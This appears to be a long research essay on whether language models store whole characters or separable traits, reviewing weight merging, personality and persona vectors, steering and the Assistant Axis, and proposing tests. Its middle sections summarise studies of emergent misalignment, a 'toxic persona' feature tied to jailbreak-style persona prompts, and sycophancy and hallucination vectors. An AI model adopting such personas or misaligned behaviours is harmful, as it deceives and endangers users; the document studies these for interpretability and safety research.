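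Fine-tuned copies of one model share most of their training, so their units stay in corresponding places. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, notes that such copies tend to lie in a connected region of parameter settings that all predict text well. A tester can therefore merge two characters trained from the same version of Llama, but not a Llama character with a Qwen one.

### What averaging weights does to the answers

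For each possible next token y, a network computes a score z(y), called a logit, and gives y a probability proportional to exp(z(y)). Take two fine-tuned models, A and B, and a merged model with a share a of its parameters from B. If the logits change linearly along the line from A to B, then

z_a(y) = (1 − a) z_A(y) + a z_B(y).

Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product:

p_a(y) ∝ p_A(y)^(1−a) × p_B(y)^a.

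This is a weighted geometric mean of the two probabilities, rescaled so that the token probabilities add up to 1. A mixture, which picks one of the models at random, would give the ordinary average (1 − a) p_A(y) + a p_B(y).

With only two possible answers, averaging logits means averaging log odds. Suppose model A gives yes a probability of 0.99 (odds of 99 to 1) and model B gives it 0.30 (odds of 0.43 to 1). The geometric mean of the odds is about 6.5 to 1, so an even merge gives yes a probability of 0.87, while an even mixture gives it 0.645. The merge is closer to A because A's probability is more extreme. The table gives the probability of yes for this pair and for a pair that disagree more sharply.

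| Share of B | 0.99 and 0.30: merge | 0.99 and 0.30: mixture | 0.999 and 0.001: merge | 0.999 and 0.001: mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 82% | 97% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 64.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 63% | 47% | 3% | 25% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

At the halfway point, a merge is indistinguishable from a mixture for both the second pair and the earlier example of blunt A and tactful B, which say yes 90% and 10% of the time. The most useful questions for testing an even merge are those on which one model is nearly certain and the other is undecided.

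Averaging logits also makes a word rare in the merged model if either original model almost never uses it. If A starts half its replies with "Listen", B starts one in ten thousand that way, and there is only one other possible opening, an even merge uses "Listen" about 1% of the time. An even mixture would use it 25% of the time. A character's verbal habits may therefore disappear from a merged model well before its opinions do.

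### Why linked traits can come apart

In the mixture of blunt A and tactful B, two answers in one response agree 82% of the time, because the same character gives both. If A's and B's answers don't depend on their own earlier ones, a merged model that averages their logits at every token behaves like the even blend, and its two answers agree only half the time.

This does not have to happen. Suppose that fine-tuning only changed the odds between two characters that the network already contained. One fine-tuned model favours A by 99 to 1, and the other favours B by 99 to 1. If the logarithm of those odds changes linearly with the parameters, the even merge has odds of 1 to 1. It is then an ordinary mixture, and two answers in one response agree 82% of the time. Averaging the final logits of the same two models at every token would give only about 57%. (The figure is above 50% because a yes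 makes A more likely even in the model that favours B.)

The persona selection model suggests the first outcome, since it describes post-training as changing how much weight each character gets. The rival view, that traits vary separately, suggests something closer to the second. Testing a merged model can therefore help decide between the two views, if the tester records which answers occur together within a response.

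### Where the linear approximation fails

Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging weights and averaging logits gave similar accuracy when the learning rate was small or moderate. At high learning rates, averaging logits worked better, and models between two fine-tuned ones sometimes made more errors than either, which is called a barrier. Ilharco and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the accuracy of models with two added task vectors and the accuracy of the corresponding averaged outputs. This is reassuring, but accuracy depends only on which answer is ranked highest, and a test of characters needs the probabilities to match as well.

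Similar rules hold at least approximately inside the network. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that when two task vectors are added to a model, its internal features are close to the sum of the features that each vector produces alone. *First-Order Steering* (2026) shows that a broad class of smooth merging methods amount to adding task vectors when the changes are small. The methods can give different results when the changes are large, and a strong character may require large changes.

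In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) attribute the success of task arithmetic to weight disentanglement, in which each task vector affects only the inputs that belong to its own task. They found that forcing models that handle images and text to be linear during fine-tuning strengthened this property. Skills such as reading road signs and recognising cars can be disentangled because they apply to different pictures. The good results for skills may not carry over to two characters, which cannot be disentangled when both have to answer the same question, such as one about euthanasia.

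The clearest sign of separate regions in language models comes from text classifiers. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) fine-tuned many copies of a model and found that some had learned brittle strategies, such as ignoring word order. Barriers tended to appear between copies with different strategies, but usually not between copies that shared one. If characters behaved like these strategies, we might expect barriers between them too. But a barrier only means that the models in between do badly at their task, not that they alternate between the two strategies.

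### Turning a personality trait up and down

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) applied task arithmetic to the Big Five traits in *Personality Vector*. They fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on dialogues that displayed a high or low level of one trait, with 10,000 dialogues for each of the ten cases. They then subtracted the original model's weights from those of each fine-tuned copy, which gave ten personality vectors for each original model. They added each vector to the original weights at 20 scales from 0.1 to 2.0 and interviewed the merged models using the 44 items of a Big Five questionnaire. GPT-4o scored the open-ended replies from 1 to 5, and its scores had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores.

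Trait scores correlated with the scale at above 0.9. In Llama, agreeableness ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, while a method that adjusts individual neurons' activity varied it only between 3.0 and 4.2. Scales above 1 exaggerated the trait beyond what the fine-tuned model had shown. At a scale of 1, the disagreeable model's introduction described it as interested only in useful people. At a scale of 2, its output called the reader a pawn to discard.

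These results don't rule out a mixture, although they look like a blend. Llama's extraversion score was 2.80 originally and 4.48 after training for high extraversion. A merged model that averaged 3.64 might be moderately outgoing in every reply, or it might be reserved in half of them and very outgoing in the others. Sun and colleagues ran every test five times at a temperature of 0.6, so comparing repeated replies to the same question would help show which.

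### Combining five traits at once

Sun and colleagues also added five vectors at a time, one for each trait, in all 32 combinations of high and low. They did this at four scales from 0.1 to 0.4, which gave 128 merged models. The table gives the correlation between the intended trait levels and the questionnaire scores, averaged over the five traits.

| Method | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the personality in the prompt | 0.834 | 0.883 |
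| Adding the vectors | 0.575 | 0.548 |
| Adding the vectors after DARE | 0.646 | 0.613 |
| TIES | 0.577 | 0.313 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.623 | 0.608 |

They blame interference for the drop from the single-trait correlations. The ten vectors had pairwise cosine similarities above 0.3, probably because all ten fine-tuned models had learned the same kind of dialogue. DARE, which reduces overlap, improved the results in both models.

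However, the narrower range of scales could alone explain much of the drop. If scores change in proportion to the scale, from the strongest low vector to the strongest high one, and random scatter stays the same, a correlation of 0.95 over scales up to 2.0 falls to about 0.57 over scales up to 0.4, even without interference. Sun and colleagues had a good reason to use the narrow range. A single vector at a scale of 2.0 did no obvious harm to the model's ability to follow instructions, but with five vectors this ability declined once the scales added up to more than 2.0.

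The table also makes the comparison with prompting look clearer than it is. The prompt describes the model as, for example, "very" sociable, and the model can repeat such adjectives in the interview. When Sun and colleagues instead measured word choice in short self-introductions, Llama with DARE had a slightly higher correlation than prompted Llama (0.304 against 0.289), although prompting still did better in Qwen.

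Some of the 32 combinations must be rarer among people than others, so the same data could test whether the network falls back on stock characters. If it pulls every personality towards the nearest familiar one, the rare combinations should miss their intended levels by more than the common ones do, and they should miss in the direction of a common combination. An average over all 32 combinations would hide this pattern.

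### Subtracting a trait and moving it to another character

If a personality vector represented a pure trait, subtracting the "high" vector should lower the trait and subtracting the "low" vector should raise it. Sun and colleagues conclude that both happened, but their scores for Llama support only one of the two effects.

| Trait | Original model | "High" vector subtracted | "Low" vector subtracted |
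|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

Subtracting either the "high" or the "low" vector lowered every score. The models had begun to reply that an AI has no feelings, and a speaker who denies having a personality scores low on every trait. Subtraction seems to have removed what the two vectors had in common, which was talking like a person. Subtracting the "high" vector lowered each score more than subtracting the "low" one, so the vectors also contain something specific to the trait.

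The vectors worked better when Sun and colleagues added them to models trained to play particular characters. A Beethoven model scored 2.4 for extraversion, but after they added the high-extraversion vector it scored 3.9 and called itself a social butterfly. They had also reduced the Beethoven update to 0.6 of its strength, which could explain part of the increase. Weakening the character alone would probably not have raised the score to 3.9, though, because the original Llama scored only 2.80. The merged model still claimed to be Beethoven and a master of his craft. A Voldemort model given the low-conscientiousness vector wrote that plans are for the weak.

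The Beethoven result fits the view that traits can change separately, since one trait changed a lot while the model still called itself Beethoven. But a sociable Beethoven is also a possible character, and a network with many characters might contain one like him.

### Gradual change and sudden switches

*Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (2024) interpolated between pairs of models fine-tuned towards opposite ends of a style, and also found gradual change, with the style score rising smoothly along the line. The models in between predicted text at least as well as the worse endpoint, so there was no loss barrier. But a mixture of two distinct characters would produce the same smooth average if the probability of one rose steadily along the line.

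A sudden change is just as ambiguous. In the table of merged probabilities, when the two models say yes 99.9% and 0.1% of the time, the merged model's probability of saying yes falls from 97% to 3% as B's share rises from 0.25 to 0.75. Averaging the logits of two confident models is enough to produce this drop, even though it looks like a switch between two characters. The usual ways of sampling can sharpen the change further. At a temperature of zero, the answer flips when its probability crosses 50%, however slowly the probability is moving. Fixing the random seed has a similar effect, because each seed has its own threshold at which the answer flips.

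An experiment on images shows why it is useful to test many intermediate settings. Fraser (2026), in *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trained a low-rank addition to an image generator that made its portraits resemble Marilyn Monroe. As he raised its strength from 0 to 1, the faces seemed to jump from one identity to another between 0.50 and 0.75, which he takes as evidence of sharp boundaries between identities. But he judged 15 images by eye, from three fixed seeds at five strengths, and a steep but continuous change between two of those strengths would look the same. The experiment is also very weak evidence about characters in language models.

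Research on merging conflicting values has a similar gap. *VC-Soup* (2026) and *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation* (2025) both add up vectors from models trained for different human values, and both warn that conflicting vectors interfere and make the merged model worse. They define success as the average reward for each value, which doesn't distinguish a blend from a mixture. A merged model that earns half the possible reward for honesty might be half-honest in every reply (a blend) or fully honest in half of them (a mixture).

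### What a moderately extraverted model can show

Merging weights can produce models with traits of intermediate strength, but this doesn't prove that ordinary training would ever produce them, because ordinary training doesn't average two finished networks.

Some evidence suggests that training passes through weights similar to those that merging produces. Ilharco and colleagues found that a task vector points in nearly its final direction early in fine-tuning, so a model that stops training early may be close to a scaled-down version of the finished one. They tested this on image models, with only a few tasks. Researchers could easily check whether it holds for personality by saving copies of a model during its extraversion training and comparing them with merges that have the same average extraversion score. If the saved copies alternate between reserved and outgoing replies while the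 merges are moderate in every reply, the merges are a poor guide to what training does.

Even a true blend would be only weak evidence against the model having separate characters if the trait is extraversion. The training text contains many moderately outgoing people, so a network could move from a shy character to a sociable one through many familiar characters in between. Sun and colleagues think their vectors strengthen traits the original model already has. They report as evidence that a fine-tuned model's internal activity was very similar to the original model's when a prompt gave the original a personality, with cosine similarities above 0.90. This supports their interpretation only slightly, because closely related models reading the same question will have similar activity anyway.

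### A test with characters that have no middle

A sharper test would merge two characters whose commitments can't be averaged into a sensible person. One might be a butcher who is proud of the trade and eats meat every day, and the other an animal-rights campaigner who believes that killing animals is murder. A person can be moderately extraverted, but hardly anyone holds both of these commitments.

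The tester first checks that the original model can play both characters when prompted. They then fine-tune one copy on the butcher and another on the campaigner, using the same number of dialogues, the same format and a modest learning rate, and repeat this with several seeds. Next, they merge the two copies by taking simple weighted averages of their full weight changes, at ten or more settings between the two. TIES would obscure the result because it chooses one direction of change for each parameter where the two copies conflict.

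Each merged model answers about eight interview questions in a single response, on topics such as work, meals, friends and laws. Half the questions should be worded so that the butcher would say yes, and half so that the campaigner would. Otherwise, a habit of repeating "yes" will look like a consistent character. Readers who don't know which setting produced the response mark each answer as the butcher's, the campaigner's or neither. With 500 responses at each setting, the rate of agreement between any two answers has a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 57% from 82%.

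Three comparisons make the results easier to interpret. The first picks one of the two fine-tuned models with equal probability for each response, to show what perfectly linked traits look like. The second runs both models together and averages their logits at every token. This shows what the linear approximation predicts, including any tendency of each model to stay consistent with what it has just written. The third fine-tunes a single model on both sets of dialogues at once, to show whether a network of that size can keep the two characters apart.

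| Responses from the intermediate models | Most natural reading |
|---|---|
| Butcher throughout or campaigner throughout, in changing proportions | The merge changed the odds between two separate characters |
| Answers from both, combined differently each time, about as often as with averaged logits | The merge acted on each answer separately |
| The same combination nearly every time, such as the butcher's job with the campaigner's opinions | Traits can move independently |
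| A consistent third person, such as a cook who seldom eats meat | The merge reached another familiar character |
| Evasions, disclaimers or nonsense | The merge failed, and the test is uninformative |

Finding that traits stay linked in merged models would be more informative than finding that they don't, because simply averaging logits tends to unlink them. If the merged models stayed in character much more reliably than the averaged logits did, something in the network would have to select a character before the network produces the words. If the traits did not stay linked, that would be weaker evidence against selection, since merging the weights may also damage whatever keeps the characters separate.

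Butchers in the training text usually eat meat, so the butcher's traits would partly stay together even in a network that had learned only which traits often occur together. The tester can control for this with a second pair of characters whose traits have no natural connection. One keeps bees, distrusts banks and gets up at five, while the other sails, trusts banks and sleeps late. Only the fine-tuning links these traits, so if they stay together after merging, ordinary correlations in the training text can't be the reason.

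## Looking for characters and traits inside the model

A network's internal state before it answers depends only on its parameters and the text so far, so two runs of the same prompt start from the same state. If a model is a mixture of blunt A and tactful B, the random sampling of words therefore determines which one appears in a given run. Once the first few words differ, a mixture's internal states should split into two groups, while a blend's should stay in one. The difference in wording alone could also cause a split, so the tester should add the same neutral sentence to every run and check whether the two groups persist and predict the next answer.

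Internal states might also help show whether the network stores whole characters, separate traits, or characters assembled from traits. Behaviour leaves this open because all three can produce the same correlations between answers.

### Directions and steering

At every token, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations (3,584 per layer in Qwen2.5 7B). The activations change from token to token, while the model's parameters stay fixed during use. Beckmann and Butlin describe the usual picture, in which the list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and some directions represent features, such as "plays basketball". The point's position along a direction, called its projection, shows how strongly that feature is present.

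The simplest way to find a trait direction is the subtraction that Weckauff and colleagues used for harmful behaviour:

v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it).

This shows only that v correlates with the trait. If blunt answers are also shorter, v may partly represent answer length. Researchers test for a causal effect by steering, which means replacing each activation h with h + s·v as the model writes, where s sets the strength. Adding v to a neutral model should produce the trait, and subtracting v from a model that shows the trait should remove it. A random vector of the same magnitude is a useful control. Researchers should also score other traits, because a direction that changes ten traits does not isolate any of them.

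The same method gives directions for whole characters. If the network stores each character separately, a pirate's direction should contain a lot that no combination of trait directions can reproduce. If it stores only traits, combining their directions should reproduce all the pirate direction's effects. If it assembles characters from traits, combining trait directions should reproduce most of those effects, but combinations should sometimes also have effects that none of their traits has alone. For example, adding three of a pirate's traits might bring in a fourth.

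### Persona vectors and the parts of "evil"

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises work by Runjin Chen and colleagues, who automated this search. Their software takes a trait's name and description, writes prompts that elicit opposite behaviours, and computes the difference in activations between them, which is the trait's vector. They focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and steering with each vector produced the corresponding behaviour. When they varied the system prompt, the evil vector was active before the model began an evil response, so it helped to predict the response.

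They also found that training on wrong answers to maths questions made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to invent facts. The three traits could have risen together because the model's character changed, or because the vectors for the three traits overlap. A tester could check for overlap by steering with one vector and scoring the other two traits.

To break "evil" down further, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

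h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction, and almost all the strengths f are zero for any given token. The directions are called features, and researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Marks and colleagues report that the evil vector broke down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, and that these features also respond to examples of these things in pre-training text.

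Critics of the character picture can say that these smaller features are the real units and that "evil" is a label for a bundle of them. Defenders can reply that a character may be a pattern built from such features, and is no less real for having parts. The breakdown supports neither side, because it doesn't show whether the parts occur together more reliably than their separate correlations would predict. Marks and colleagues caution that their own evidence may be skewed, because features that a model reuses from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features it learns later, so researchers may be finding mostly the reused ones.

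### The toxic persona feature

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to study GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning. The search had four steps:

1. Record how active each feature is on 44 test prompts, before and after fine-tuning.
2. Rank the features by how much their activity rose, and keep the top 1,000.
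3. Steer with each of these, and keep the ten that most strongly control misalignment.
4. Interpret the ten by reading the texts that activate them most.

The strongest of the ten features, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to make a chatbot break its rules by adopting a persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features involve sarcasm.

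Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature made aligned models misaligned in up to 62% of cases. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

These results are good evidence that fine-tuning strengthens something the network learned in pre-training, but weaker evidence that it is a whole character. If the toxic persona feature represented a complete villain, steering with it should produce all of the villain's habits. Steering with it led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, whereas one of the sarcasm features did cause errors.

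Different fine-tunes also activated different sets of features. Training on obviously bad advice raised two sarcasm features, while training on subtly bad advice raised one for understatement. Insecure code produced the most distinctive pattern, possibly because Wang and colleagues generated the code examples by a different method from the advice. No model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the effect of any single feature. The fine-tuned models therefore don't all seem to share one stock villain character, and each is better described as a combination of features. This is consistent with the models having separate traits, but also with their having characters made up of those traits.

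The experiment also shows that internal measurements can reveal changes that behavioural tests miss. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when 5% of the training examples were bad, but misaligned answers appeared only when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) started from characters instead of traits. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. They then put the same 240 questions to Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B under every prompt, so each model gave 1,200 responses per role. Another model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all. They averaged the activations separately for full and partial role-play and left out the responses that didn't play the role.

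They next used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, covered 70% of the variation among roles. If each of the 275 roles had its own unrelated direction of equal size, reaching 70% would take about 190 components. This is evidence against the idea that the network stores every character separately. The remaining 30% could still hold details specific to individual characters, such as a pirate's vocabulary.

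The first component was nearly the same in all three models, with bards and ghosts towards one end and reviewers and consultants towards the other. The default Assistant was very close to the reviewer and consultant end, only 3% of the way in from the most extreme role. On the other leading components, it was in the middle part of the range.

Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average for all fully played roles. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to claim another identity. For example, Qwen said it was born in São Paulo when asked to be an economist. Part of this effect follows from the definition, because a response counted as full role-play only if the model didn't mention being an AI.

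The axis seems to predate post-training. Gemma's base model had nearly the same components as its chat model, but it was run on responses that the chat model had written, so some similarity was expected. Steering provides better evidence. When Lu and colleagues gave two base models the opening "My job is to" and steered them towards the Assistant, the continuations described more therapists and consultants and fewer religious callings. Post-training appears to have attached the Assistant to helpful human types already represented in the network.

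To study drift, the researchers had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The target models stayed near the Assistant end when discussing code or editing text, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the user's latest message predicted a model's position well (R² of 0.53–0.77, where 1 is perfect) but hardly predicted the change from the turn before (0.10). So "drift" may be a misleading word for much of this movement, which looks more like a context-dependent character responding to each message. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker who dealt in inside information, then returned to the Assistant's range after some ordinary how-to questions.

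The axis also has a causal effect on behavior. Lu and colleagues raised any activation whose projection onto the axis fell below a set minimum, which cut harmful responses to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on capability tests. But distance from the Assistant doesn't show which character the model has adopted instead. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

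Average activations, like average scores, hide the difference between a mixture and a blend, so a tester should plot each response's projection separately.

The space of characters may also be curved. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) mapped about 2,000 personas in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and concluded that they lie on a curved surface of 15 to 23 dimensions. They then used distances between personas to predict which of two personas would behave more like a third. Straight-line distance was right 61–62% of the time and distance along the surface 66–68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accounting for the curve helped, but these were easy comparisons, in which one candidate's behaviour differed from the third persona's at least three times as much as the other's did. Even distance along the surface therefore misses a lot of what distinguishes the personas' behaviour.

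### When two traits can be added

If traits are directions, a tester should be able to build a character by adding them. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, state a theorem about when this works for two traits, i and j. They start from an activation h, add the first trait's vector at full strength and the second's at an adjustable strength λ:

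h(λ) = h + vᵢ + λvⱼ.

Let α be the inner product of the two directions after scaling each to length 1. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The theorem assumes that each vector works well alone, that trait scores change almost linearly with small changes in the activations, and that training for a trait acts mainly along that trait's direction, with a small relative error β. It then has two parts:

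- If α ≥ 0, every λ ≥ 1 − α + Cβ expresses both traits, where C is a constant. The errors stay small as long as λβ does.
- If α < 0, at least one trait falls short by a fixed amount, whatever λ is.

To see why in a simplified case, suppose that both vectors have length 1, that h starts at zero on both traits, and that a trait appears at full strength when its projection is at least 1. The sum has a projection of 1 + λα on the first trait and λ + α on the second. With α = 0.3 and λ = 0.7, these are 1.21 and 1, so both traits appear at full strength. With α = −0.5, the first trait requires λ to be at most 0 and the second requires it to be at least 1.5, so no value of λ produces both at full strength.

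The second part depends on fixing the first vector's strength at 1. With α = −0.5, doubling both vectors gives a projection of 1 on each trait. In general, both vectors need a strength of 1/(1 + α), which is 10 when α = −0.9 and infinite for exact opposites. Such large additions may take the activations outside the range where the linear assumption holds. The theorem therefore rules out only one method of combining opposed traits, and a prompt might succeed where that method fails. For slightly opposed traits, the method nearly works. With α = −0.05 and λ = 1, both traits reach 95% of full strength.

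The theorem also cannot show that traits are the real units, because it assumes that they behave like directions. Ma and colleagues tested whether their trait scores stay stable when prompts change, but not how pairs of traits combine. They acknowledge that a trait's effects may be curved or depend strongly on context.

The theorem still matters for the search for implausible combinations. Trait directions relate to each other much as traits do in human impressions of personality, so traits that seldom go together in people will often have a negative α. Those combinations would then be hard to produce even in a network with no stored characters, so their rarity would be poor evidence for the character picture. Combinations of unrelated traits should be easy to produce, such as harmful conduct and self-assessment, whose directions Weckauff and colleagues found to be nearly perpendicular.

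### A strong trait in broken text

Strong steering can damage the writing, and a tester might mistake this for an incoherent character. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two small models towards six personas. GPT-4.1 mini scored each response from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for the coherence of the text. One persona was a "loser" who expects to fail and blames bad luck. The table shows the scores for single answers from Qwen2.5 7B, which had already been prompted to play the loser. The user had missed a deadline and asked what to tell the team.

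| Steering strength | Trait score | Text-coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8 | 89.5 |
| 1.0 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
| 2.0 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
| 2.5 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

The last answer rambles about cosmic alignment and long odds, but it is defeatist throughout, so the trait is consistent even though the text is not. Conversely, a chatbot that was both warm and contemptuous could still write clear sentences and get a high text-coherence score. A character can also lose points on text coherence for behaviour that fits him, since a defeated man might well ramble.

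A tester should therefore score the clarity of the text and the fit between traits separately, and compare traits only among responses whose text is clear. Standard knowledge tests can't replace the text score, because accuracy on MMLU changed by less than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths where the text was incoherent. Costa and Vicente's finding that their fine-tuned models kept their MMLU scores is therefore less reassuring than it seemed.

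Izawa and colleagues also found that in each model, the same three attention heads contributed most to all six personas. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Steering only those three heads usually gave a better balance between expressing the trait and preserving the quality of the text. The personas evidently share components, which is a reason to doubt that each character has a separate circuit. But the same heads could carry either traits or whole characters.

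### Predicting a trait nobody has tested

The most useful measurement would compare predictions of an untested trait based on the traits already measured with predictions based on the character's identity. If characters are only labels for sets of traits, identity should not improve the prediction once the tester knows a few of the traits.

Suppose half of a model's responses come from a drill sergeant and half from a punk singer. Both are blunt and loud, but the sergeant says yes to questions about respecting rules 90% of the time and the singer 10%. Predicting their answers from those two traits is therefore right half the time, while predicting from the character is right 90% of the time. If the tester also measures one related attitude, such as approval of dress codes, which the sergeant expresses 90% of the time and the singer 10%, predicting from traits alone is right 82% of the time.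 With three such attitudes, this rises to 88%.

With enough measured traits, a tester can always predict as well as with the character, so a single comparison shows little. The tester should report how many traits it takes to match the character. If two or three are enough, critics are right that the character adds nothing beyond the traits. If the character still predicts better than dozens of traits, it is the more efficient description, which is what Dennett's criterion for a real pattern requires.

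This test is fair only if the trait-based prediction is a good one. The prediction should use the known correlations between traits, which are available from the 385 trait directions in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*. The tester also shouldn't name the character in the prompt, because the words "drill sergeant" already suggest respect for rules. It is better to give samples of the character's earlier replies on other subjects. Judges can match these samples to a list of candidate characters fixed in advance, with each candidate's untested traits already written down.

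Invented characters allow a stricter test. A tester could fine-tune a model on equal numbers of dialogues from four people:

- a beekeeper who rises early and trusts banks
- a beekeeper who rises late and distrusts them
- a sailor who rises early and distrusts them
- a sailor who rises late and trusts them

Only the combination of hobby and wake-up time identifies the person and so predicts their attitude to banks. Neither predicts it alone, and adding up their separate effects does no better than chance. A network could memorise this one rule without representing a person, so each character should have a dozen such attitudes. The tester can then change one attitude with a little further training and see whether the others change.

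Researchers could run an internal version of the test with data that already exist, because Lu and colleagues computed directions for 240 traits as well as for their roles. For each role, they could find the combination of trait directions that comes closest to the role's direction and subtract it:

remainder = role direction − closest combination of trait directions.

In a space of 5,000 dimensions, 240 random directions would account for only about 5% of a role direction's squared length, so a much better fit from the 240 trait directions would show that roles and traits share structure. The researchers should then steer with the remainder, the part of the role direction that the traits don't account for. If it doesn't change the model's answers to new questions about values, the traits were enough. If it still moves the answers towards the character's, the network represents something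 about the character that the 240 traits miss. That might be another trait, so they would need to repeat the test with a longer list. They should also score opinions and ignore vocabulary, since the remainder might affect only how the model talks, such as making it say "arr" for a pirate.
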